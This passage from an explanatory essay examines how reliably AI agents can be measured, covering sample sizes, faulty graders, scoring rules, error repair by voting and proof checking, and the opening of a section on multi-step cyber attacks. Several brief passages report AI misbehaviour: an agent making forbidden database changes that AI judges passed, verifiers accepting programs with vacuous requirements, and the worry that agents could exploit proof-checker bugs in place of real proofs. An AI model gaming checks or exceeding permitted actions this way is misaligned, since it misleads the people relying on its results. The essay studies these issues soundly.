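The rule of three assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the work the agent will do. Suppose an agent always fails a kind of request that makes up 1% of its work. A test of 300 separate, randomly chosen requests has a 95% chance of including at least one of that kind. If the tester instead runs ten requests 30 times each, the chance is less than 10%, although the test still has 300 runs.

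This is one of METR's reasons for not reporting a 99% time horizon. In a note on the method's limits, a lead author on METR's original paper estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each task length, more than METR's whole set held in early 2026. Without enough variety, the tasks might leave out the kind of problem the agent fails on in actual use. According to the note, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because its mistakes are costly and hard to spot.

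METR says the very short tasks among them are also harder to design and to time people on. Running them would be easier. METR's standard evaluation has about 1,000 runs and should take about a day, although problems with the tasks and the software usually extend it to a week or two.

The grading also has to be wrong in far fewer than 1% of cases. If 2% of the tasks are broken, a perfect agent scores 98%, so no agent would have a 99% time horizon at any task length. If such faults affected only 1% of runs, a perfect agent would still have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs in a set of 300.

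Benchmarks often have much higher error rates than that. Cuadron and colleagues found faults, such as wrong answers in the grading key or ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 original *τ-bench* airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, where the models were significantly more accurate. Researchers at Princeton also found faults in their own software for GAIA. A missing component made agents fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet. Other faults could raise scores, because agents could read the correct answers in a file or find copies of the benchmark online. The researchers fixed these problems before publishing the final results.

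A grader that misses failures is more dangerous than one that reports false ones, because it can make an unsafe agent look reliable. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service episodes on τ²-bench and compared several ways of grading them. An AI model acting as a judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but it agreed with the benchmark's own grading in only 56.2% of cases. In 11 episodes, the agent made a forbidden change to the database. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on what information it had, and a stronger judge still passed six. A simple program caught all 11 by checking for changes when none were expected.

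The rule of three limits only the rate of failures that the grader can detect. If a grader catches one failure in 11, a clean record over 300 runs limits the true failure rate to about 11% rather than 1%. A grader that catches five in 11 would bring the limit down to 2.2%. Running the test ten times as often would lower these limits only if the grader has some chance of catching every kind of failure, because more runs can't reveal a kind that it always passes.

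### Safety targets that testing cannot confirm

Engineers in older industries work to much lower failure rates than any agent benchmark can show. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for industrial safety equipment. Equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown valve, must fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed at level 1, and less than once in every 10,000 at level 4, the strictest. Rabanser and colleagues give one in 100,000 for level 4, but that is the lower end of the level's range.

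The rule of three shows how much failure-free operation it would take to confirm each target with 95% confidence:

| Target | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Agent fails fewer than 1 in 100 runs | 300 runs |
| Agent fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs | 3,000 runs |
| Agent fails fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs | 300,000 runs |
| Industrial safety equipment, level 1 | 30 demands |
| Industrial safety equipment, level 4 | 30,000 demands |
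| Aircraft, catastrophic failures | 3 billion flight hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 aircraft at once would still take 340 years.

The rows use different units, so comparing them requires accounting for how often each system acts. An agent that makes 100 transfers an hour and gets 99.999% of them right makes a mistake about once every 1,000 hours. That is a million times as often as the aviation target allows, but the target covers only catastrophic failures, and aviation rules allow less serious ones to happen more often. A wrong $20 transfer is less serious than a failure of a plane's flight controls, so it does not need to be as rare.

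In 1993, two papers argued that testing alone could not show that software meets the strictest of these targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid the impossibly long test times by combining several less reliable programs. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would all fail together once in a billion uses if their failures were independent. But programmers who write separate versions of the same software can make the same mistake on the same difficult case. If 1% of one program's failures also affect the other two, all three fail together about once in 100,000 uses. To confirm that shared failures are rare enough, engineers would need as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

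Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through what a clean record says about the future. If an engineer starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. The calculation is similar for agents. With every failure rate from zero to 100% equally plausible at the start, the chance that n clean runs will be followed by m more is

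(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 clean runs, the chance that the next 300 will all be clean is 50%. To raise that chance to 99%, the tester would need about 30,000 clean runs, which is 100 times the number the agent still has to do.

Engineers can begin testing with more confidence if they have other evidence, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, or a good record in similar use. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that such evidence could support somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours. Regulators still approve aircraft software, relying on strict rules for how companies design, review and test it rather than requiring a statistical demonstration that it meets the target.

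Agents are easier to test this way than aircraft because many copies can run at once in simulation. A company with enough varied tasks and a dependable grader could afford 3,000 runs, and perhaps 300,000 if the tasks were short. But Rabanser and colleagues point out that the engineering definition of reliability requires knowing what counts as a failure, how often each kind of request will arrive, and the conditions in which the system will operate. None of these is settled for a general-purpose agent, which may meet websites, tools and instructions that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

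The evidence also goes out of date. If a developer replaces the model or a supplier changes its data format, the agent may start to fail in new ways. Strictly, the count of clean runs then restarts from zero. At METR's ideal pace of 1,000 runs a day, a test of 300,000 runs would take 300 days, and the developer would probably have released a new model by then.

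## How scoring rules hide the gap between benchmarks and real work

The measured failure rate depends on what the scoring rule counts as a failure, no matter how many runs a tester performs. A benchmark can give credit for unfinished work, keep the best of several attempts, or rely on automatic tests that miss defects. It can also weight all failures equally, even when some do more harm than others. Each of these rules can produce a score that overstates how good the work is for the person who needs it.

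### Credit for unfinished work and extra attempts

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software company. Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points, and an agent that doesn't finish a task keeps only half the credit it earned, so four points out of five count as 0.4. In results from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Without the halving, the unfinished tasks would have added 18 percentage points instead of 9, so the same runs could have scored 30%, 39% or 48% depending on the scoring rule.

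Partial credit also depends on how much weight the designers give each part of the job. In one software task from Khanal and colleagues, the agent has to fix a program that sends too many queries to its database. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that made the program faster but corrupted the data would still earn at least 0.60, even though most database owners would prefer a slow program to corrupted data. Because web pages change, the grader for the benchmark's web research tasks accepts partial matches for names and a range of values for quantities, so even a task with full marks may contain errors.

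Extra attempts raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. In *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 solved 72.5% with one attempt and 79.4% with several. To get the higher figure, the system discarded attempts that broke the project's existing tests, and a scoring model chose from the rest. That figure is fair for a product that works this way, because the selection did not use the hidden tests that determine the score. Pass@k would be more lenient, since it counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, even if the system can't identify which one.

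### Tests that miss defects

A program can pass all its tests and still be unfit to use. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automatic tests with a review of the whole submission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to add to the project.

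Four of the 15 submissions passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not work properly despite passing. Submissions that failed the tests had most of these other problems about as often, so passing did little to predict the quality of the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission ready, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

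The comparison was small, and METR's own staff made the judgements. For a larger comparison in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 SWE-bench Verified problems and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which.

The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human solutions, so some of their rejections reflected differences in taste. METR therefore divided the AI models' merge rates by 0.68. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' scores under the automatic tests and under the maintainers from 35 points to 24. Those two gaps imply that, on average, roughly 58% of the models' solutions passed the tests and the maintainers would have merged roughly 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

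METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a solution as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half of those from the automatic tests, so finishing touches alone do not explain the gap. Maintainers rejected some solutions for untidy code, but others because they broke something else or did not fix the original problem.

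The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

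### Harmless and ruinous failures in one average

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) asks professionals to compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the benchmark, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. A loss for dull slides counts the same as a loss for dangerous advice. OpenAI also had experts rate the severity of GPT-5's failures, and the experts rated about 3% of them catastrophic. Two models with the same win rate could differ tenfold in their share of catastrophic failures.

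In October 2026, OpenAI published a large set of AI-written mathematical results. It later withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others the same day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Counting manuscripts with problems would group all 17 together, even though 14 needed only revisions.

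### How often agents finish the work researchers give them

Benchmark designers choose the tasks, but in a workplace the users do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study published in November, measured how well coding agents did on tasks from the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated time for a person | Finished without human intervention, March | October |
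|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks of watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the tasks of writing code to run finished models for users. The 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the failures were missed faults and how many were false alarms.

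In an earlier report, from September 2026, OpenAI said that an AI classifier examined the agents' work, estimated how long each task would take a person, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It updated its method for the November figures, so some details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain cases can make the reported success rate quite inaccurate. If 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The classifier can also make mistakes, especially on work whose quality even researchers would disagree about.

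Counting tasks completed with human help also raises the success rate. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Including them would therefore give a success rate more than double the rate for work done alone. The relevant rate depends on whether someone will be available to help.

The researchers' choice of tasks is a more serious problem for measuring progress. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers divide their requests equally between the two, the overall success rate is 52%. If they learn what agents are good at and make three-quarters of their requests about monitoring, the rate rises to 66% even though the agents haven't improved. The overall rate can also understate progress, because researchers who trust their agents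 more may give them harder work. OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegated could have affected the trend.

The success rates also leave out work that researchers keep for themselves. In the September report, high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents produced. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for the November study criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

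Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The 26% is a share of all the work, weighted by how long each task would take a person, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on work that researchers chose to delegate.

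### Naam's comparison with benchmark time horizons

Ramez Naam used OpenAI's study and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. His benchmark figure was an extrapolated 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts would predict.

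Naam had converted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons, and critics questioned the index. METR's November result suggests an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 5.4 hours, which would remove most of the 133-fold gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic's models may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would be a poor guide to the best AI systems. This is a good reason not to compare the leading benchmark result with another company's internal results. But Naam also compared each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for the models they covered, and found gaps of 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, still based on the converted index.

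Some real requests are also impossible for anyone, perhaps because the necessary data no longer exists or the idea doesn't work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but researchers often discover the problem only by trying. If impossible tasks make up the same share of work at every length, they shorten the 80% horizon by the following factors under two of the models of how success falls with task length:

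| Share of tasks that are impossible | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 15% | 3.7 | 9 |
| 19% | 18 | about 120 |
| 20% or more | no 80% horizon | no 80% horizon |

If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, and if 19% are impossible, it has to succeed at almost 99%. An 80% horizon for real work may therefore depend as much on the share of impossible requests as on the agent's ability. Impossible tasks affect a 50% horizon much less. Even if 15% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of only 1.3 under a constant hazard and 1.6 under the Weibull.

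A comparison at 50% success is therefore a useful check on Naam's argument. A log-logistic curve, the shape that METR uses, drawn through the middle of OpenAI's two October bands gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. The comparisons then look like this:

| Comparison | Benchmark horizon | OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio |
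|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success, Naam's benchmark figure | 26.7 h | 12 min | 133 |
| 80% success, estimated from METR's November result | 2.7–5.4 h | 12–16 min | 10–27 |
| 50% success, METR's November result | 27 h | 2.2 h | 12 |

These are rough estimates from two points on OpenAI's curve, and METR may have tested different models from the ones OpenAI's researchers used. Naam still seems to be right that horizons on real work are much shorter, although his 133-fold gap is several times too large.

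### Stricter standards or vaguer tasks?

A gap between benchmark scores and real work can arise because users require a higher success rate on the same tasks or because real work is less clearly defined. In Naam's comparison, the higher success rate explains little of the gap, which is already about twelvefold at a 50% success rate and widens by at most a factor of about two at 80%.

Part of the twelvefold gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to each task, whereas a company's own researchers know its code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff to fix problems in METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its researchers would need, a two-hour task at OpenAI could count as ten hours or more in METR's tests. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as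 the typical difference between METR's human testers would raise or lower METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR's studies of code are better evidence on strict grading because they applied two standards to the same work. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 38% under the tests, but none of the submissions that METR's staff reviewed met the stricter standard. The model's time horizon predicted about 43% on tasks of that length, so working in a real project seems to have lowered its success rate on the tests only slightly. Nearly all of the shortfall came from requirements that the tests did not cover. The stricter standard had a smaller effect in the 2026 study, lowering the average from about 58% to 33% after the adjustment for maintainers' tastes.

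But those tasks had clear descriptions and known solutions. Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that much workplace activity has neither. People may have to work out what needs doing, deal with colleagues, and adjust to changing goals, and they may not agree afterwards on whether the result is good.

There is some evidence that agents do worse on tasks that resemble real work. METR's original paper rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning how many features of real work they had. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model of the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. However, Benjamin Todd points out that success on messier tasks was rising at a similar rate. This would mean that agents are still improving at messy work but reach a given level of ability later.

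Training may partly explain the lower level. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which works best in subjects such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the result. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires judgement.

Kinds of work differ in the skills they require as well as in how vague they are. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Yet clicking the right button is a well-defined task. A twelvefold gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's research could therefore arise from different skills, even if both were equally clear and strict.

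Nobody has yet separated these causes for research work. To do so, someone would need to take a random sample of delegated tasks, rate how clearly each was specified, and have both an automatic test and an experienced researcher grade the same results.

### When strict scoring hides progress

All-or-nothing scoring can mislead in the opposite direction by making steady progress look like no progress. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examined reports that language models suddenly gain abilities once they reach a certain size.

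In one test, researchers gave arithmetic problems to OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the smaller models scored close to zero and the largest did much better. When the researchers instead counted how many changes an answer needed to become correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. A larger set of questions also showed that the smaller models sometimes got every digit right, but too rarely for a short test to detect.

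"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" exam
ines BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the sudden abilities others had reported there appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model rated the correct option highest. The paper also shows that a strict enough scoring rule can create apparent jumps in the abilities of image models.

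The product rule shows how this happens. Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last, and the task has 200 steps that must all succeed:

| Model | Step accuracy | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 0.004% |
| Second | 97.5% | 0.6% |
| Third | 98.75% | 8% |
| Fourth | 99.375% | 29% |
| Fifth | 99.69% | 53% |

On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the first two models could easily both score zero. Counting only completed tasks would show no progress and then a sudden rise. The step error rate halves with each model, so it shows the steady trend. For a zero-failure task, the completion rate is still what matters to the user, but the error rate shows earlier that completions are about to rise.

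The share of solutions that METR's maintainers would merge hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but this hid progress. Many more of the newer model's solutions passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, so they were closer to acceptance.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures AI agents' work on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animations, in two ways. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and they compare different agents' work directly. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent passed on only 2.5% of projects. Newer agents did steadily better in the direct comparisons, even though nearly all of their work was still unacceptable.

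## How checking and retrying make a zero-failure task tolerant

An agent with 95% step accuracy completes a 20-step zero-failure task only 36% of the time if nobody repairs its errors. Repair can raise that figure a long way without making the agent better at any single step. Suppose the agent makes errors at a rate e, and a person or a program catches and undoes a share r of them in time. The rate of errors that remain is

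e × (1 − r)

and the chance of finishing n steps becomes (1 − e(1 − r))^n. With a 5% error rate, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | Errors that remain | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% | 0.6% | practically never |
| 50% | 2.5% | 60% | 8% | practically never |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

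An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can finish tasks about ten times longer at the same success rate. But at any fixed repair rate below 100%, it will eventually fail if the task is long enough.

An error counts towards r only if the agent notices and fixes it. In two of Dokme and colleagues' environments, the best model's rate of fixing errors was 54%. An agent that noticed 90% of its errors and fixed 54% of those would have an r of 49% and would finish the 20-step task 59% of the time.

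Often the easiest repair is to throw the step away and do it again. If a check detects a share d of wrong answers and accepts every right one, the chance that the answer finally accepted is wrong is

e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

For an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%, this gives 0.52%, almost the same as the simpler formula. The two formulas give very different results on a hard step. If the agent is wrong 99% of the time and the check detects 99% of wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong, because the agent produces 99 wrong answers for every right one and the check misses about one of those 99. Harder steps therefore need a better check for the same error rate among accepted answers.

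How often the agent checks its work also matters. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its checks are never wrong. If it can check only the finished result, it needs 169 attempts on average, or nearly 17,000 steps. If it can check each step before going on, it needs about 105 steps.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied correction at every step of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. When earlier researchers asked leading models to solve the whole puzzle, the success rate dropped to zero beyond five or six disks.

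The system, called MAKER, prompts the model for one move at a time. Each call includes the standard method for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next call. No call includes the long record of earlier moves, so the model cannot get confused by it or copy old mistakes from it.

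MAKER then puts every move to a vote. It asks the model for the same move several times, until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree on a single rival, which is the worst case. A sequence in which the right answer wins with j votes against it has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Its mirror image, in which the rival wins, has probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The first is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is, so the chance that the right answer wins is

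p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote is 99.9% accurate, the odds that the leading answer is right are 999 to 1 after a single vote, about a million to one when it is two votes ahead, and about a billion to one when it is three ahead. A million-step task needs a lead of three at each step, because with a lead of two it would still go wrong about once on average.

The next table gives the lead that the formula requires for a 95% chance of completing the whole task without an error:

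| Accuracy of one vote | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The number of calls is about s × k / (2p − 1), where p is the accuracy of each call, so it grows in proportion to s × ln s, only a little faster than the number of steps. At 99.9% accuracy, going from a million steps to a billion takes about 1,300 times as many calls.

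This favourable growth depends on splitting the task into small pieces. If each call had to produce many moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if every move matched, which is rare for long answers. At 99% accuracy, the paper's formulas imply that asking for 100 moves per call would double the cost of the million-step task, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

Finally, MAKER discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such answers often came from reasoning that had gone wrong. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for short answers but about 10% for those over roughly 700 tokens. Few answers were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it did more to reduce repeated errors on the same step. If errors were independent, only one or two steps in the whole run should have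 had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. Many more did when the software accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones.

For the full run, the researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, because it had the lowest estimated total cost of the proprietary models. They required a lead of three votes, so the run took more than three million calls. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

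One move took 18 votes. Some of the wrong answers came from reading a list of disks from the wrong end, which made the largest disk on a peg appear to be on top. The right answer won, but voting would have made an error more likely if the misreading had been more common. When 40% of votes are right and 60% agree on one wrong answer, the right answer wins 23% of the time if winning requires a lead of three votes, and less than 2% if it requires a lead of ten.

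The puzzle has several features that most work lacks. Every prompt includes the known method, so the model only has to carry it out. Each step is tiny, and a short description of the disks contains everything the model needs. Each step also has exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches, whereas two good replies to a customer's complaint would rarely match. The errors were also largely independent, as no step went wrong in both of two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps.

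Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model could follow instructions for a very long time, and their result shows that it can when the work divides up this neatly. In a first experiment with a more general version of the system, where models also split the task into steps, it multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. Whether agents can split an office job or a research project into steps this small is an open question.

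### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has no such fixed recipe, but it has a better check than voting. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the rules. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in a blog post, *Prediction*, that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the agent will have to try again.

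In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, following the route that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents produced 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines in 11 days. The only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. If each theorem had had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody had checked them, the chance that all were right would have been about one in seven trillion.

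The agents made many mistakes. On the third day, one of them relied on a false claim about certain functions and dropped its planned route after another agent pointed out the error. Agents also checked most statements for truth before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones early. Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false statement, but without these checks the agents could have wasted days looking for one.

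A checker does not stop agents from losing direction. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that in the first attempt at Fermat, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The successful attempt used a platform with a shared map of which statements were proved and which were still needed. The failed runs still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, because a checked theorem stays correct whatever happens to the rest of the project.

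The Fermat agents knew that a proof was possible because Wiles had already found one. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, had no known proof until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one on 20 November 2026. Alpöge made it with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same day that Lean's kernel had accepted all 175,187 files. An author who made a fatal mistake in one file in 10,000, with nothing to catch it, would get that many files right about once in 40 million tries.

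*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites an account of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. This is the strongest evidence against the view that small errors must defeat AI systems on long zero-failure tasks, but it comes from work where failed attempts can be retried without penalty. The relevant measure for such a search is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with a very large k. A bank transfer allows only one attempt.

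### Verified software

The same method works on programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Claude turned the tests into theorems about every possible input up to a size limit, and found bugs that the tests had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

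A proof of this kind isn't limited by the rule of three, because it covers all the inputs instead of a sample. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee applies only to 239 specific entry points in the libraries, to inputs under 64 MB, and to a model of one type of processor and operating system. The theorems rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but not wrong answers.

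### When repair fails

Repair needs a reliable check, reversible actions, enough time and money to retry, and errors that not every copy of the agent makes.

A check can fail because the checker has a bug or because it tests the wrong thing. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. People worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran several independent checkers on the proof in addition to the kernel (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They also used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean's public library.

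Few projects get that much scrutiny. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used another research group's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 simple programming problems in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against stated requirements. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no requirement about what the program should return. Dafny still checked other things, such as whether the program would finish, but it would be a mistake to read the 99.1% as the share of correct programs.

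Adding a requirement does not help if it is too weak. In one of the paper's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the requirement is only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that accepts a program only if it has a requirement tied to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the accepted programs still failed hidden tests. At the lower rate, if faults were independent, a product that needed 20 such programs would have all of them right only 9% of the time.

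Even a perfect check can't make an irreversible error repairable. Suppose that five of the 20 steps in the opening example take effect immediately and irreversibly, and that the agent can check them only afterwards. Repairing every error on the other 15 steps would raise the completion rate only to 77%, because the agent must still get those five right on the first try. The unapproved transfer in Rupawalla's simulated bank was such a step, since a later check could have detected the violation but not prevented it.

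The remedy is to check a proposed action before carrying it out. A payment that an agent has drafted but not sent is as easy to discard as a bad line in a proof, and several copies of the agent can vote on whether to send it. This only works for errors that can be detected before the action is taken. An agent may catch a wrong account number if it has the invoice to compare it with, but it may not be able to predict what a command will do on an unfamiliar computer system.

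Retrying also uses up time and money. With a perfect check and 95% step accuracy, an agent's chance of finishing a 100-step task depends on how many failed steps it can afford to redo:

| Redos available | Completes the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 10 | 98% |

Allowing ten redos has almost the same effect as permitting ten errors. If the allowance runs out, the task becomes a zero-failure task again. Checking also uses up the allowance, as it did when the Gemma 3 models tested by Sinha and colleagues filled their context window with checks.

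Voting cannot correct an error that all copies share, however many copies vote. A vote among copies of GPT-5 would not have helped on the METR tasks that it failed in every run, because there would have been no right answer to choose. One such error is enough to make a long task fail. If one step in 100,000 led most copies to the same wrong answer, a million-step task would contain about ten such steps. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, so that the copies are less likely to make the same mistake. Lean's users similarly run checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages, so a false proof gets through only if it exploits a flaw in every checker.

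## Multi-step cyber attacks as a test case

An attacker breaking into an organisation first searches for flaws in its software or setup. The search can fail almost any number of times, because someone with a copy of a program can try thousands of ideas in private and needs only one to work. The attacker then has to move from machine to machine through the organisation's network to reach the data or controls they want. If someone is watching the network, one conspicuous mistake at this stage can end the attack.

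The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. For two weeks, its staff used several models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for setup mistakes. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. A dead end in such a search wastes only time and computing power.

How much error a multi-step attack tolerates depends on the target. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two test attacks by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The testers got into both organisations. The water facility noticed quickly and shut them out, but the government organisation did not act on its security alerts.

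Where defenders do respond to alarms, each retry gives them another chance to catch the intruder. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each action has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. An intruder who gets every step right the first time stays unnoticed in 52% of attacks, while one who needs five tries per step takes 160 actions and stays unnoticed in only 4%. If nobody responded to alarms, both would complete the attack.

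### How AISI scores an attack

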